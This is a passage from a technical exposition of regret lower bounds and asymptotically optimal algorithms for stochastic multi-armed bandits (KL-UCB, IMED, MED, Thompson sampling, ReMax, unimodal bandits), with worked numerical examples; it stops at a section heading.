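Lai and Robbins proved the bound with a different argument that also gives a stronger conclusion. They choose a confusing instance whose divergence per pull, I, is close to the minimum, and two numbers 0 < α < δ < 1. Let B be the event that the algorithm pulls arm a fewer than (1 − δ)(ln T)/I times. If B occurs on the confusing instance, the algorithm spends nearly all rounds on suboptimal arms. The expected number of suboptimal pulls on this instance grows more slowly than T^α, so by Markov's inequality P′(B) is of smaller order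 than T^(α−1).

To transfer this to the true instance, Lai and Robbins split B according to the size of the log-likelihood ratio L:

- If L is at most (1 − α) ln T, a history is at most T^(1−α) times as likely on the true instance as on the confusing one. This part of B therefore has a probability of at most T^(1−α) · P′(B), which tends to 0.
- If L is larger, fewer than (1 − δ)(ln T)/I pulls have produced more than (1 − α) ln T of evidence. By the law of large numbers, that many pulls produce at most about (1 − δ) ln T, so this part also has vanishing probability.

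The probability of B on the true instance therefore tends to 0. In nearly every run, the algorithm pulls arm a almost as often as the bound requires. This is stronger than a bound on the expectation alone, which would allow an algorithm to never pull the arm in half of its runs and pull it twice as often as required in the other half.

*Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) still uses this argument, splitting an expectation at a threshold for the log-likelihood ratio, and traces the current form of the inequality to work from 2019 onwards. The argument also works when the best policy on the confusing instance pulls arm a only part of the time. In *Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Policies under a Cost Constraint* (2015), for example, pulls have costs and the optimal policy may divide its pulls between two arms. If arm a is one of the two, the probability that a good algorithm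 pulls it in only a vanishing fraction of rounds is again of smaller order than T^(α−1).

A third route is even shorter. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) uses the inequality

E[L] ≥ E[ln X] − ln E′[X]

for positive quantities X. In an ordinary bandit, let X be one plus the number of pulls of all arms other than a. On the true instance, ln X averages at least (1 − p) ln(1 + T), because the logarithm is concave. On the confusing instance, X averages at most 1 + T^α. The difference is again (1 − α) ln T to first order.

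Lai and Robbins studied laws with one unknown parameter. Their regret constant has KL(νₐ, ν*) in the denominator, where ν* is the best arm's law. This requires the class to contain laws with means just above any given mean, and KL(νₐ, ν) to vary continuously as the mean of ν approaches μ* from above. Under these conditions, the infimum of KL(νₐ, ν) over laws ν in the class with means above μ* equals KL(νₐ, ν*).

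Burnetas and Katehakis replaced this divergence with the infimum over all distributions in the class whose mean exceeds μ*. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Minimal-Exploration Allocation Policies* (2015), they extended and simplified the earlier theory, allowing each arm's distribution to depend on a vector of unknown parameters. Like Lai and Robbins, they bounded the number of pulls in probability.

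The difference between the two formulas can be large. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the best arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with mean 0.6, and that another arm gives 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The divergence from this arm's distribution to the best arm's is infinite, because the best arm never gives 0.4. A formula with this divergence in the denominator would suggest that the arm needs hardly any pulls. The closest alternative distribution found in the previous section occasionally gives 1, and the divergence to it is only 0.203, so the arm needs about 45 pulls at T = 10,000.

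Kaufmann and colleagues later derived the Burnetas–Katehakis bound from the inequality for events, but only for instances with a unique best arm. Garivier and colleagues removed that restriction and all remaining conditions on the class. If several arms tie for best, the confusing instance leaves all of them unchanged.

### Weakening consistency

Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui call an algorithm α-consistent if, on every instance, its regret grows more slowly than T^b for every b > α (*Lower Bounds and Selectivity of Weak-Consistent Policies in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, 2013; first circulated in 2011 as *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*). Ordinary consistency is the case α = 0. In the proof, the algorithm may now pull suboptimal arms almost T^α times on the confusing instance, so the required evidence falls to (1 − α) ln T and the lower bound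 on pulls becomes (1 − α)/K times ln T. With α = 1/2, which allows regret to grow like √T on some instances, the lower bound for the middle arm in the running example is about 226 pulls, half as many as before.

Some algorithms gain from this. In each round t, the algorithm UCB(ρ) pulls the arm with the highest value of its average reward plus √(ρ ln t / n), where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. For ρ below 1/2, Salomon and colleagues prove that UCB(ρ) is (1 − 2ρ)-consistent but not α-consistent for any smaller α. With ρ = 0.25 and two arms that always give rewards of 0 and 0.75, UCB(ρ) pulls the worse arm at most about 0.44 ln T times, whereas an algorithm that is consistent for all reward distributions on [0, 1] must pull it at least 0.72 ln T times.

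The lower regret here comes with higher regret on other instances. Suppose one arm is a fair coin and the other always gives a reward slightly below 0.5. If the coin's early rewards are poor, its index can stay below the constant arm's for the rest of the run. This happens with probability about T^(−2ρ) and causes regret proportional to T. The expected regret is therefore roughly of order T^(1−2ρ), or √T for ρ = 0.25.

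This also means no algorithm can be best on every instance once the requirement is relaxed. Salomon and colleagues prove that, for ρ below 0.4, no algorithm can asymptotically match, on every instance, the better of UCB(ρ) and a given consistent algorithm. But within the class of consistent algorithms, Burnetas and Katehakis constructed policies that reach the lower bound on every instance.

Hannan consistency is weaker still, requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T. The fraction q still tends to 1 on the confusing instance, but possibly arbitrarily slowly, so the proof gives no fixed rate for ln(1/(1 − q)). Replacing ρ ln t with ln ln t in the index gives a Hannan-consistent algorithm with regret of order log log T whenever both arms give constant rewards.

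Even so, no algorithm can have regret of smaller order than log T on every instance. Such an algorithm would be consistent, so the lower bound would apply to it and contradict its low regret.

### Restricting the class

The confusing instance must belong to the class, because consistency constrains an algorithm only on instances in the class. Suppose the designer of the running example knows that every arm's mean is 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8. A consistent algorithm may then perform badly on an instance in which the middle arm has mean 0.61, so that instance cannot be used for the bound. The closest instance in the class that makes the middle arm optimal gives it mean 0.8. The KL divergence for the middle arm therefore rises from 0.0204 to 0.223, and the number of pulls at T = 10,000 falls from 451 to 41. The Lai and Robbins formula would still give 451, but it does not apply because the class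 has no means just above 0.6.

The proof also assumes that changing one arm's law leaves the instance in the class. This can fail when arms share structure. For example, if the mean rewards must lie on a straight line, raising one changes others. The divergence decomposition still holds, but samples from several arms then help distinguish the two instances. A later section derives the resulting bound.

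### Rivals that one observation can exclude

A confusing instance must allow every outcome that the true instance allows, a requirement known as absolute continuity. If an alternative instance violates it, the divergence is infinite, and the inequality holds without requiring any particular number of pulls.

The condition applies in one direction only, so a rival may produce rewards that the true arm never does, such as the occasional large rewards of the previous section. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that the divergence between any two laws in the class is finite, which excludes the class of all laws between 0 and 1 because it contains both coins and constant arms. Garivier and colleagues do not need this assumption, because rivals at infinite divergence do not affect the infimum.

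*An Asymptotically Optimal Policy for Uniform Bandits* (2015) considers rewards that are uniform on intervals with unknown endpoints. Suppose one arm is uniform on [0, 1] and the best arm has mean 0.6. Stretching the first arm's interval to slightly beyond [0, 1.2] would make it the best arm, and no reward from the true arm can rule out this alternative. The divergence between the two distributions is close to ln 1.2 ≈ 0.182, so the arm needs about 51 pulls at T = 10,000. Shifting the interval to [0.15, 1.15] would also make the arm best, with mean 0.65, but any reward below 0.15 rules that alternative out.

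If the designer knows that every interval has length 1, stretching is impossible and every rival is a shift. The confusion cost is then infinite, and the bound is trivial. An algorithm can do much better than log T by always pulling the arm with the highest value of its lowest reward so far plus one half. This value never underestimates an arm's mean, so for the best arm it never falls below 0.6. The algorithm permanently drops the arm on [0, 1] after its first reward below 0.1, which takes ten pulls on average.

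### Common mistakes

Several errors can produce a wrong bound or an empty one:

- Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence. The expected pulls refer to the true instance, so the true law must come first. The mistake is easy to miss when the means are close: for the middle arm, it changes 451 pulls to 457. For an advertisement with a click rate of 1% and a best rate of 10%, it changes 129 pulls to 64. The reverse order is correct when the pull count refers to the rival instance. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) uses it in this way to show that runs with large regret cannot be too rare.
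- Changing the optimal arm's law. Take the background section's example of lowering the best arm's mean from 0.6 to 0.49. The algorithm pulls that arm about 9,500 times in 10,000 rounds, and each pull adds 0.024 to the evidence. The total is about 230, far above the required 9.21, so the inequality holds even if the algorithm never pulls the middle arm.
- Using a rival that only ties with the best arm. If the middle arm's mean is exactly 0.6 in the rival instance, an algorithm can ignore it there without any regret. The rival's mean must be strictly above 0.6, and only the final bound may pass to the limit.
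- Moving the rival as the horizon grows. Consistency bounds the regret on each fixed instance, but the horizon at which the bound takes effect may be later for rivals closer to a tie. The proof must therefore fix the rival, let T grow, and only then choose a closer rival. Letting the rival depend on T requires a guarantee that covers all these instances at once, such as the explicit logarithmic bound on pulls that Garivier and colleagues assume for their finite-horizon result.
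- Treating the number of pulls as fixed in advance. An algorithm often abandons an arm because its first rewards were poor, so in runs with few pulls the rewards do not look like independent draws from the arm's law. The divergence decomposition allows for this dependence, whereas a standard test for a fixed sample size does not.

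## Choosing a bandit algorithm that attains the bound

A consistent algorithm needs about (ln T)/K(νₐ, μ*) pulls of each suboptimal arm a. It cannot compute this number, because it knows neither the arm's reward law nor the best mean, but it can substitute estimates. Let ν̂ₐ be the observed frequencies of the rewards from arm a, Nₐ the number of pulls of that arm so far, and μ̂* the highest average reward of any arm. The arm with that average is the leader. The quantity

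Eₐ = Nₐ · K(ν̂ₐ, μ̂*)

measures the evidence against the hypothesis that arm a is better than the leader appears to be. For Bernoulli arms, the data are e^Eₐ times as likely under the arm's own average as under a mean of μ̂*. For the leader, Eₐ is zero.

### From evidence to a choice

KL-UCB (the last three letters stand for "upper confidence bound") gives each arm a score. The score is the highest mean that the arm's data do not yet reject, when rejection requires evidence of about ln t in round t:

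Uₐ = max { x : Nₐ · K(ν̂ₐ, x) ≤ ln t }.

The algorithm pulls the arm with the highest score, and a score can be high because the arm has given good rewards or because there is little data on it. Burnetas and Katehakis proposed the general form in 1996. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, analysed it for rewards between 0 and 1, using the Bernoulli divergence kl in place of K. Replacing kl with twice the squared gap gives UCB(ρ) from the previous section with ρ = 1/2, called UCB from here on. The variant KL-UCB+ lowers the required evidence from ln t to ln(t/Nₐ).

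DMED (deterministic minimum empirical divergence), which Honda and Takemura introduced in 2010, keeps a list of the arms against which the evidence is still insufficient. An arm is on the list if Eₐ + ln Nₐ ≤ ln t, and the algorithm works through the list in some order. Honda and Takemura (2015), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of a New Bandit Algorithm for Semi-Bounded Rewards*, turned the left-hand side into an index and dropped the list. Their algorithm IMED (indexed minimum empirical divergence) pulls the arm with the smallest value of

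Iₐ = Eₐ + ln Nₐ.

The first term penalizes arms for evidence that they are suboptimal, and the second penalizes arms that already have many pulls. The leader's index is just the logarithm of its pull count.

MED, the randomised member of the family, draws arm a with probability proportional to exp(−Eₐ). Maillard sampling uses the same rule but replaces K with the Gaussian divergence. In *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms*, Baudry, Suzuki and Honda (2023) trace Maillard sampling to Maillard's 2011 thesis and note that other researchers later reinvented it as SoftElim.

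### One round, worked through

Suppose that after 470 rounds of the running example, the averages equal the true means. The evidence level is ln 470 ≈ 6.15.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls | 400 | 60 | 10 |
| Average reward | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Evidence Eₐ | 0 | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| IMED index (lowest wins) | 5.99 | 5.32 | 4.14 |
| KL-UCB score (highest wins) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
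| KL-UCB+ score (highest wins) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| MED probability | 69% | 20% | 11% |

IMED and both versions of KL-UCB pull arm 3, the arm with the worst average. Its ten pulls are too few to rule out a mean above 0.6, because the data are only about six times as likely under a mean of 0.3 as under 0.6. All three IMED indices are below 6.15, so DMED has every arm on its list. MED most often pulls the leader. Maillard sampling, with the variance set to 1/4 for rewards between 0 and 1, pulls the arms with nearly the same probabilities as MED (68%, 21% and 11%), because the squared gap is a good approximation for these means.

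If the next two pulls of arm 3 both give 0, its IMED index rises to 5.52 and IMED pulls arm 2 next. KL-UCB would pull arm 3 once more, because the arm's KL-UCB score would still be 0.74.

### Why IMED makes the right number of pulls

IMED pulls arm a only when the arm's index is no higher than the leader's. The leader's index is the logarithm of its pull count, which is at most ln t. So whenever IMED pulls arm a,

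Nₐ · K(ν̂ₐ, μ̂*) + ln Nₐ ≤ ln t.

As data accumulate, K(ν̂ₐ, μ̂*) approaches its true value, K(νₐ, μ*). The algorithm therefore stops pulling arm a once Nₐ reaches about (ln t)/K(νₐ, μ*), the leading term of the lower bound, and pulls it again only as ln t grows.

The term ln Nₐ makes no difference in the limit, because it grows like ln ln t, but it matters at ordinary horizons. If every estimate in the running example were exact, the indices at T = 10,000 would balance at about 192 pulls of the middle arm and 31 of the worst arm, compared with 451 and 50 without ln Nₐ. Actual runs need more pulls than this because the estimates fluctuate. Still, Honda and Takemura prove that when all rewards are bounded, IMED's regret eventually stays below the regret constant times ln T by at least a fixed multiple of ln ln T. The lower bound allows this, since it only fixes the coefficient of ln T.

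To make the argument rigorous, they fix a small δ and first consider rounds in which μ̂* is above μ* − δ. Lowering the threshold by δ reduces the confusion cost by at most about δ/(1 − μ*). The arm's own rewards may make the cost look smaller by a similar amount, but the probability of a larger error falls exponentially with the number of pulls, so such errors add only a bounded number of pulls. The total for these rounds is at most

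ln T / (K(νₐ, μ*) − 2δ/(1 − μ*)) + a constant that depends on δ.

### When the best arm looks bad

In the remaining rounds, the best arm's rewards have been low by chance and every arm's average is below μ* − δ. These rounds are the hard part of the proof, because an algorithm that stops pulling the best arm gets no more data to correct that arm's low average.

An extreme case shows how IMED recovers. Suppose the arm with mean 0.6 gives 0 in each of its first N pulls, while the average of a rival arm stays at 0.5. The evidence against the best arm is N · kl(0, 0.5) = N ln 2, so its index is N ln 2 + ln N. The rival is the leader, and its index is the logarithm of its own pull count. IMED therefore returns to the best arm only once the rival has about N · 2^N pulls, which is 10,240 for N = 10.

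But such a run of zeros is rare. It has probability 0.4^N, so its expected contribution to the wait is N · 2^N · 0.4^N = N · 0.8^N. Summed over all N, this is only 20 pulls, however long the horizon. The sum is finite because the rival's mean is below 0.6. If it were also 0.6, the wait after such a run would be N · 2.5^N, its expected contribution would be N, and the sum would be infinite.

The general proof follows the same pattern. While the best arm's index is at most x, IMED can pull each other arm at most e^x times, because the index of a pulled arm is at least the logarithm of its pull count. A best arm with N pulls therefore returns after each rival has received at most

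N · exp(N · K(ν̂, μ* − δ))

pulls, where ν̂ is the best arm's observed distribution. The probability that K(ν̂, μ* − δ) exceeds a large value u is at most about e^(−λNu), up to a factor that grows linearly in N. The exponent λ is greater than 1 because the threshold is below the arm's true mean. Long waits are therefore rare enough that their expected total is finite.

This total can be huge. In the running example, the denominator of the leading term in the middle arm's bound is positive only if δ is below about 0.0041. With δ that small, the constant for underestimation exceeds 10²² pulls. The finite-time theorem proves that IMED is optimal in the limit, but it gives no useful guarantee for this instance at any realistic horizon.

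For KL-UCB, Garivier and Cappé instead bound the probability that the best arm's score falls below its true mean. They raise the required evidence from ln t to ln t + 3 ln ln t, which makes this probability of order 1/(t ln t) and the expected number of rounds where this happens at most 7 ln ln T. With ln t alone, their bound on the number of these rounds would be of order (ln T)³, larger than the regret itself. In practice the extra term is large, raising the required evidence from 9.2 to 15.9 at 10,000 rounds, and they recommend leaving it out.

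As a result, the algorithm with a proof was not the one people were advised to run. *A Note on KL-UCB+ Policy for the Stochastic Bandit* (Honda, 2019) supplied the missing proof for Bernoulli rewards by applying the waiting-time argument from DMED and IMED to KL-UCB. The proof covers both the plain level ln t and the level ln(t/Nₐ) of KL-UCB+, whose optimality had been unknown.

Using the correct confusion cost does not guarantee that an algorithm attains the bound in every class. Honda points out that for Gaussian rewards with unknown mean and variance, the regret of the original KL-UCB grows like a power of T. This can happen because the cost, ½ ln(1 + Δ²/σ²), depends on a variance that the algorithm must estimate. Suppose KL-UCB starts with two pulls of each arm, and the best arm's two rewards are both low and very close together. The estimated variance σ̂² is then tiny, and KL-UCB does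 not pull the arm again for about Δ²/σ̂² rounds. Two rewards lie within a small distance s of each other with probability proportional to s, so the wait exceeds t rounds with probability proportional to 1/√t. The expected wait up to the horizon therefore grows like √T.

### Which guarantee holds for which class

Garivier and Cappé's theorem covers all rewards between 0 and 1. It bounds the regret of KL-UCB with the Bernoulli divergence, in the limit, by

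Σₐ Δₐ / kl(μₐ, μ*) · ln T.

For Bernoulli arms, this guarantee equals the lower bound. For other distributions on [0, 1], the confusion cost is usually larger than kl, so the algorithm explores more than necessary. For example, the arm from the earlier table that gives 0.4 or 0.6 has a confusion cost of 0.203, but the algorithm uses the Bernoulli value of 0.020 and pulls the arm about ten times as often as necessary. By Pinsker's inequality, the guarantee is still at least as good as UCB's.

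Cappé, Garivier and colleagues (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation*, prove optimality for two broader settings:

- For regular one-parameter exponential families, KL-UCB with the family's own divergence makes at most (ln T)/K expected pulls of each suboptimal arm, plus a term of order √(ln T).
- For laws on [0, 1] with finitely many reward values, positive means and a best mean below 1, a version called empirical KL-UCB achieves the same leading term, plus a term of order (ln T)^(4/5) · ln ln T.

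Empirical KL-UCB uses the observed reward frequencies and allows the rival law to place probability on the reward 1, even if the arm has never produced it. Otherwise, an arm whose first rewards were all 0 would keep a score of 0 forever. For arbitrary laws on [0, 1], Cappé and colleagues could prove optimality only for a modified version. According to Baudry and colleagues, optimal KL-UCB algorithms now exist for that class and for heavy-tailed rewards with a known bound on E|X|^(1+ε).

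IMED's theorem requires a known upper limit on the rewards but no lower limit. Honda and Takemura prove that IMED attains the lower bound if the upper limit is 1, the best mean is below 1, and at least one best arm has a tail that decays exponentially. If every arm has such a tail, the regret exceeds the leading term by at most a constant. The formula for the confusion cost with rewards between 0 and 1 does not involve the lower limit, and they prove that this remains true when the lower limit is unknown or does not exist.

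The missing lower limit matters for problems such as network routing, where the reward is the negative of a delay that may be very long. A designer could impose a generous lower limit and use KL-UCB with the Bernoulli divergence, but this would increase regret. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but the designer allows for values down to −9. Rescaling to the unit interval turns means of 0.5 and 0.6 into 0.95 and 0.96, and the divergence falls from 0.0204 to 0.0012. The algorithm then pulls the worse arm about seventeen times as often, whereas IMED's index does not change.

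MED has been proved optimal for the widest range of reward distributions. Baudry and colleagues prove this for one-parameter exponential families, Gaussian distributions, bounded distributions and several classes defined by moment bounds. In one of these classes, the bound applies to moments about each arm's own mean. Agrawal, Juneja and Koolen had left this case for future work, and MED was the first algorithm proved optimal for it. For a few classes with unbounded rewards, the proof requires dividing the exponent Eₐ by a factor slightly above 1, which makes MED explore a little more.

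All these results concern independent arms. For arms that share a linear structure, *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) replaces the divergence term in IMED's index with the squared estimated gap divided by a measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

### The original experiments

Garivier and Cappé first simulated two Bernoulli arms with means 0.9 and 0.8, using 50,000 runs of up to 20,000 rounds. In theory, UCB should pull the worse arm 50 ln T times and KL-UCB 22.5 ln T times. KL-UCB did pull it less often, but by less than this factor of about two. They also found that 1,000 runs were too few for reliable averages and made risky algorithms look better than they were, because rare runs in which an algorithm abandons the best arm account for much of the regret.

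Their second scenario imitates online advertising. The best of ten Bernoulli arms has mean 0.1, and the other nine have means of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, with three arms at each value. The squared gap is a poor measure of evidence when rewards are this rare, and KL-UCB had much lower regret than UCB. The constants in front of ln T in the theoretical regret bounds are about 17.4 for KL-UCB and 65.4 for UCB. KL-UCB's average regret over 50,000 runs was close to the lower bound.

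Cappé and colleagues tested non-binary rewards over 20,000 rounds. With six arms that had Poisson rewards cut off at 10, KL-UCB with the Poisson divergence had about a tenth of the regret of UCB or of KL-UCB with the Bernoulli divergence, averaged over 10,000 runs. Empirical KL-UCB, which does not assume a Poisson law, had regret between these. With five arms that had exponential rewards cut off at 10, the Bernoulli version barely improved on UCB, because the means were not close to either end of the interval. Empirical KL-UCB had the lowest regret, lower even than the version built for exponential rewards, which ignores the cut-off.

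Honda and Takemura compared IMED with its competitors in four settings, averaging 10,000 runs in each:

- the ten-armed advertising problem
- five arms with exponentially distributed delays, with mean delays from 1/5 to 1
- five arms with normal rewards cut off outside [0, 1]
- the same five arms cut off only above 1

IMED and KL-UCB+ had almost the lowest regret throughout, and KL-UCB+ was slightly better of the two. For the delays, a version of KL-UCB that was given the exponential form did little better than algorithms that were given only the upper limit. For the normal rewards on [0, 1], algorithms that used the full observed distribution did much better than KL-UCB or Thompson sampling designed for Bernoulli rewards.

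DMED performs very differently in the two groups' experiments because the groups used different rules. The experiments in both KL-UCB papers used the condition Eₐ ≤ ln t, which omits the term ln Nₐ and keeps arms on the list for longer. Garivier and Cappé called the rule with that term DMED+ and found that it outperformed the version without it. Their poor results for "DMED" therefore do not apply to the algorithm that Honda and Takemura proved optimal.

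### Thompson sampling and MED

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a Bayesian algorithm that starts with a prior distribution over each arm's mean and updates it after every reward. In each round it samples a mean for each arm from the updated distribution, called the posterior, and pulls the arm with the highest sample. The probability that it pulls a given arm therefore equals the posterior probability that the arm is best.

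The confusion cost governs how often the algorithm picks a bad arm, even though it does not appear in this description. For a Bernoulli arm with a uniform prior and S rewards of 1 in N pulls, the posterior probability that the mean exceeds x equals the probability of getting at most S heads in N + 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. If S/N is below x, this probability falls exponentially in N at the rate kl(S/N, x). MED's probability exp(−Eₐ) falls at the same rate when x is the leader's average.

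The two rules have the same rate but different factors in front of it. For arm 3 in the worked round, the posterior probability of a mean above 0.6 is about 3%. Thompson sampling with uniform priors would choose the three arms with probabilities of about 90%, 7% and 3%, compared with 69%, 20% and 11% for MED. Thompson sampling explores less in that round, but the leading term in the number of pulls is the same for both rules in the long run.

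Baudry and colleagues use this similarity to build a common proof. They show that an algorithm has logarithmic regret if its probability of choosing each arm satisfies certain upper and lower bounds and the class of reward distributions satisfies a few conditions. The proof applies directly to MED, but for Thompson sampling they analyse a slightly modified version, TS*, whose choice probabilities are easier to bound. They conclude that MED and TS* are two variants of one exploration strategy, which helps explain why such different algorithms are optimal for almost the same classes.

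Whether Thompson sampling works can still depend on the prior. For Gaussian rewards with unknown mean and variance, Honda notes that the Jeffreys prior, a standard "uninformative" prior, makes regret grow as a power of T. Baudry and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different prior makes the algorithm optimal for the same class of rewards.

### ReMax: choosing as if several attempts counted

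ReMax also starts from a posterior, but it chooses the arm probabilities that maximise the expected value of the best of M arms drawn independently with those probabilities. With M = 1, it would always pick the leader. With M ≥ 2, a second draw of the leader adds nothing, so some probability goes to arms that might turn out to be better. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, and language-model researchers use related objectives that reward the best of several answers. *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (Tong, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) gave the first regret bounds for ReMax.

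Their analysis relies on a balance condition, which is that at the optimum, every arm with positive probability has the same expected improvement over the best of the other M − 1 draws. To calculate roughly what this implies, suppose there are two Gaussian arms with variance 1. Arm 1 leads by Δ and has many pulls, arm 2 has N pulls, and p is the probability of drawing arm 2.

Arm 1 improves on the other draws only if all of them are arm 2. This has probability p^(M−1), and the improvement is about Δ. Arm 2 improves on them only if its mean is above arm 1's despite the data, which has a posterior probability of about exp(−NΔ²/2). Setting the two expected improvements equal gives, up to less important factors,

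p ≈ exp( −NΔ² / (2(M − 1)) ).

With M = 2, the exponent equals MED's. With M = 3, it is half as large, so ReMax needs twice as many pulls of arm 2 before it chooses that arm as rarely as MED does.

This calculation matches a theorem by Tong and colleagues. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1 and arms whose means all differ, the limiting constant in front of ln T is at most M − 1 times the regret constant, so ReMax with M = 2 is asymptotically optimal for these instances. If two suboptimal arms have equal means, Tong and colleagues prove only a bound of order √(T ln T). Each tied arm keeps a small chance of improving on the other, which can delay the algorithm's return to a best arm that had poor early rewards.

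They tested an approximate version of the algorithm on 16 arms with means 0, 0.1, ..., 1.5. Averaged over 100 runs, M = 3 had the lowest regret after 20,000 rounds, while M = 2, the value that is optimal in the limit, was close to Thompson sampling. Between 50 million and 100 million rounds, regret grew at about the same rate for M = 2, Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, and faster for M = 3 and M = 4.

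Tong and colleagues also measured the waiting times that matter in the proofs. In an experiment with three arms, they replaced the best arm's first reward with an unusually low one, at a quantile q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁷. As q fell, the average wait before the next pull of that arm rose from tens of rounds to millions, roughly in proportion to 1/q. The overall expected wait is finite only if this growth is slower than 1/q. The measured growth was only slightly slower, so the proof is stronger evidence than the simulation that the expected wait is finite.

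### Practical differences

None of these algorithms needs to know the horizon, but they differ in their other inputs and in their computing cost.

| Rule | Inputs besides the data and the class | Randomised | Main work in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB | round number, evidence level | no | a score for every arm |
| DMED | round number | no | K for every arm except the leader |
| IMED | none | no | K for every arm except the leader |
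| MED | none in most classes | yes | K for every arm except the leader |
| Thompson sampling | prior | yes | a posterior draw for every arm |
| ReMax | prior, M | yes | optimising the choice probabilities |

For Bernoulli rewards and other one-parameter families, computation time hardly matters, because the confusion cost has a simple formula and a few Newton steps give the KL-UCB score. It matters more when the class contains all distributions on an interval. Empirical KL-UCB must then solve an optimisation problem for every arm, including the leader, whose list of observed rewards grows in almost every round. Cappé and colleagues consider it suitable only for horizons below about ten thousand rounds. IMED skips the optimisation for the leader, whose confusion cost is zero. The other arms have only about ln t observations each, so the average work per round grows like ln t.

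Thompson sampling avoids this optimisation, but sampling from the posterior can be difficult outside simple families. For classes with a known moment bound, Baudry and colleagues propose a version that needs neither a parametric family nor an optimisation step.

Randomisation helps when an algorithm must make many choices before results arrive. Baudry and colleagues cite a crop-management problem with few growing seasons but several locations in each. In the worked round, if a farmer had to assign 100 fields at once, IMED and KL-UCB would put all 100 on arm 3, because their choice changes only when new data arrive. MED, which randomises, would assign about 69, 20 and 11 fields to the three arms.

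## Deriving the bound when arms share structure

For independent arms, the closest confusing instance changes only one arm. When arms share structure, that instance may not belong to the class. Suppose five Bernoulli arms have means 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the designer knows that the means rise to a single peak and then fall, as revenue might as a shop raises its price. Raising only the last arm's mean to 0.61 would create a second peak, so that instance is outside the class. A confusing instance in which the last arm is best must also raise the fourth arm's mean above 0.6, so pulls of either arm provide evidence against it.

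When arms share structure, separate bounds for each arm no longer determine the regret constant. The constant depends instead on which combination of pulls rules out every confusing instance with the least regret.

### The Graves–Lai programme

As before, consistency requires the expected evidence against each rival to reach ln T, up to lower-order terms, but that evidence can now come from several arms.

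Let ηₐ be the expected number of pulls of arm a divided by ln T. The rates must satisfy one constraint for every confusing instance, and the regret divided by ln T is the sum of ηₐΔₐ. The regret constant is therefore the value of this optimisation problem:

minimise Σₐ ηₐ · Δₐ over all rates ηₐ ≥ 0,

subject to Σₐ ηₐ · KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) ≥ 1 for every confusing instance ν′.

Graves and Lai proved the bound in 1997 for controlled Markov chains. *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits* (Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere, 2017) derives the bandit version by treating each arm as a control rule that ignores the state, and it assumes a unique best arm. Balsubramani allows ties, so a rival instance must keep the reward distribution of every optimal arm unchanged while making none of those arms optimal. For decision processes, a later section adds constraints on how the learner can move between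 states.

The problem is a linear programme with one unknown per arm and usually infinitely many constraints. For independent arms, the constraints separate and the solution is ηₐ = 1/K(νₐ, μ*), as before. In general, the most confusing instance is the rival with the smallest weighted sum Σₐ ηₐ · KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ), so it depends on the rates. If an algorithm pulls one arm more often, a rival that differs on other arms may then have the smallest sum.

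### One peak

In the five-arm example, every rival keeps the third arm's mean at 0.6 but has its peak to the left or right of that arm. The means must rise from the third arm to the new peak, so the neighbour on that side has a mean above 0.6. Enough pulls of the two neighbours therefore exclude every rival. The pulls of each neighbour are also necessary, because raising only that neighbour's mean to slightly above 0.6 produces a rival that still has a single peak.

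Combes and Proutiere (2014) proved this in *Unimodal Bandits* for arms on any graph in which every suboptimal arm has a path to the best arm along which the means rise. The regret constant is the usual sum of gap divided by divergence, but taken only over the best arm's neighbours. In this example, this restriction lowers the constant from 10.19 to 7.37, and adding a hundred worse arms at the ends of the line would not change it.

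The same means give a different solution if the designer knows only that adjacent means differ by at most 0.2, which is a Lipschitz condition. A rival that raises the fourth arm's mean from 0.5 to 0.6 must then raise the fifth's from 0.3 to at least 0.4. Pulls of the fifth arm, which the algorithm needs anyway, provide about 12% of the evidence against this rival, so the fourth arm needs fewer pulls. Combes and colleagues give the linear programme for this class, and solving it for the example gives a constant of 8.94.

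The table shows the leading term in the number of pulls at T = 10,000.

| Class | Mean 0.2 | Mean 0.4 | Mean 0.5 | Mean 0.3 | Regret constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent arms | 28 | 114 | 451 | 50 | 10.19 |
| Adjacent means within 0.2 | 28 | 83 | 398 | 50 | 8.94 |
| Single peak | 0 | 114 | 451 | 0 | 7.37 |

A zero means only that the number of pulls can grow more slowly than ln T. The algorithm must still try the outer arms to find the peak.

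### Climbing to the peak with IMED-UB

*Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence for Unimodal Bandits* (Saber, Ménard and Maillard, 2021) adapts IMED to this structure. Its algorithm, IMED-UB, pulls every arm once, then applies IMED's rule only to the leader and its neighbours.

Suppose the first rewards put the arm with mean 0.2 in the lead. IMED-UB then compares it only with the arm next to it, which has mean 0.4. The waiting-time argument for IMED implies that the algorithm cannot go long without pulling this better neighbour. Once the neighbour leads, the comparison includes the arm with mean 0.6. Every suboptimal arm has a neighbour with a higher mean, so no suboptimal arm keeps the lead forever.

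Saber and colleagues prove that IMED-UB pulls each neighbour of the best arm about (ln T)/KL times and every other suboptimal arm at most on the order of √(ln T) times, so it is asymptotically optimal for rewards from a one-parameter exponential family. OSUB, an earlier algorithm by Combes and Proutiere, applies KL-UCB to the same neighbourhood and also attains the bound for Bernoulli rewards. Unlike IMED-UB, OSUB regularly forces a pull of the leader to keep the leader's average reliable. When the arms lie on a line, it does this once in every three rounds that an arm leads.

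### Several peaks

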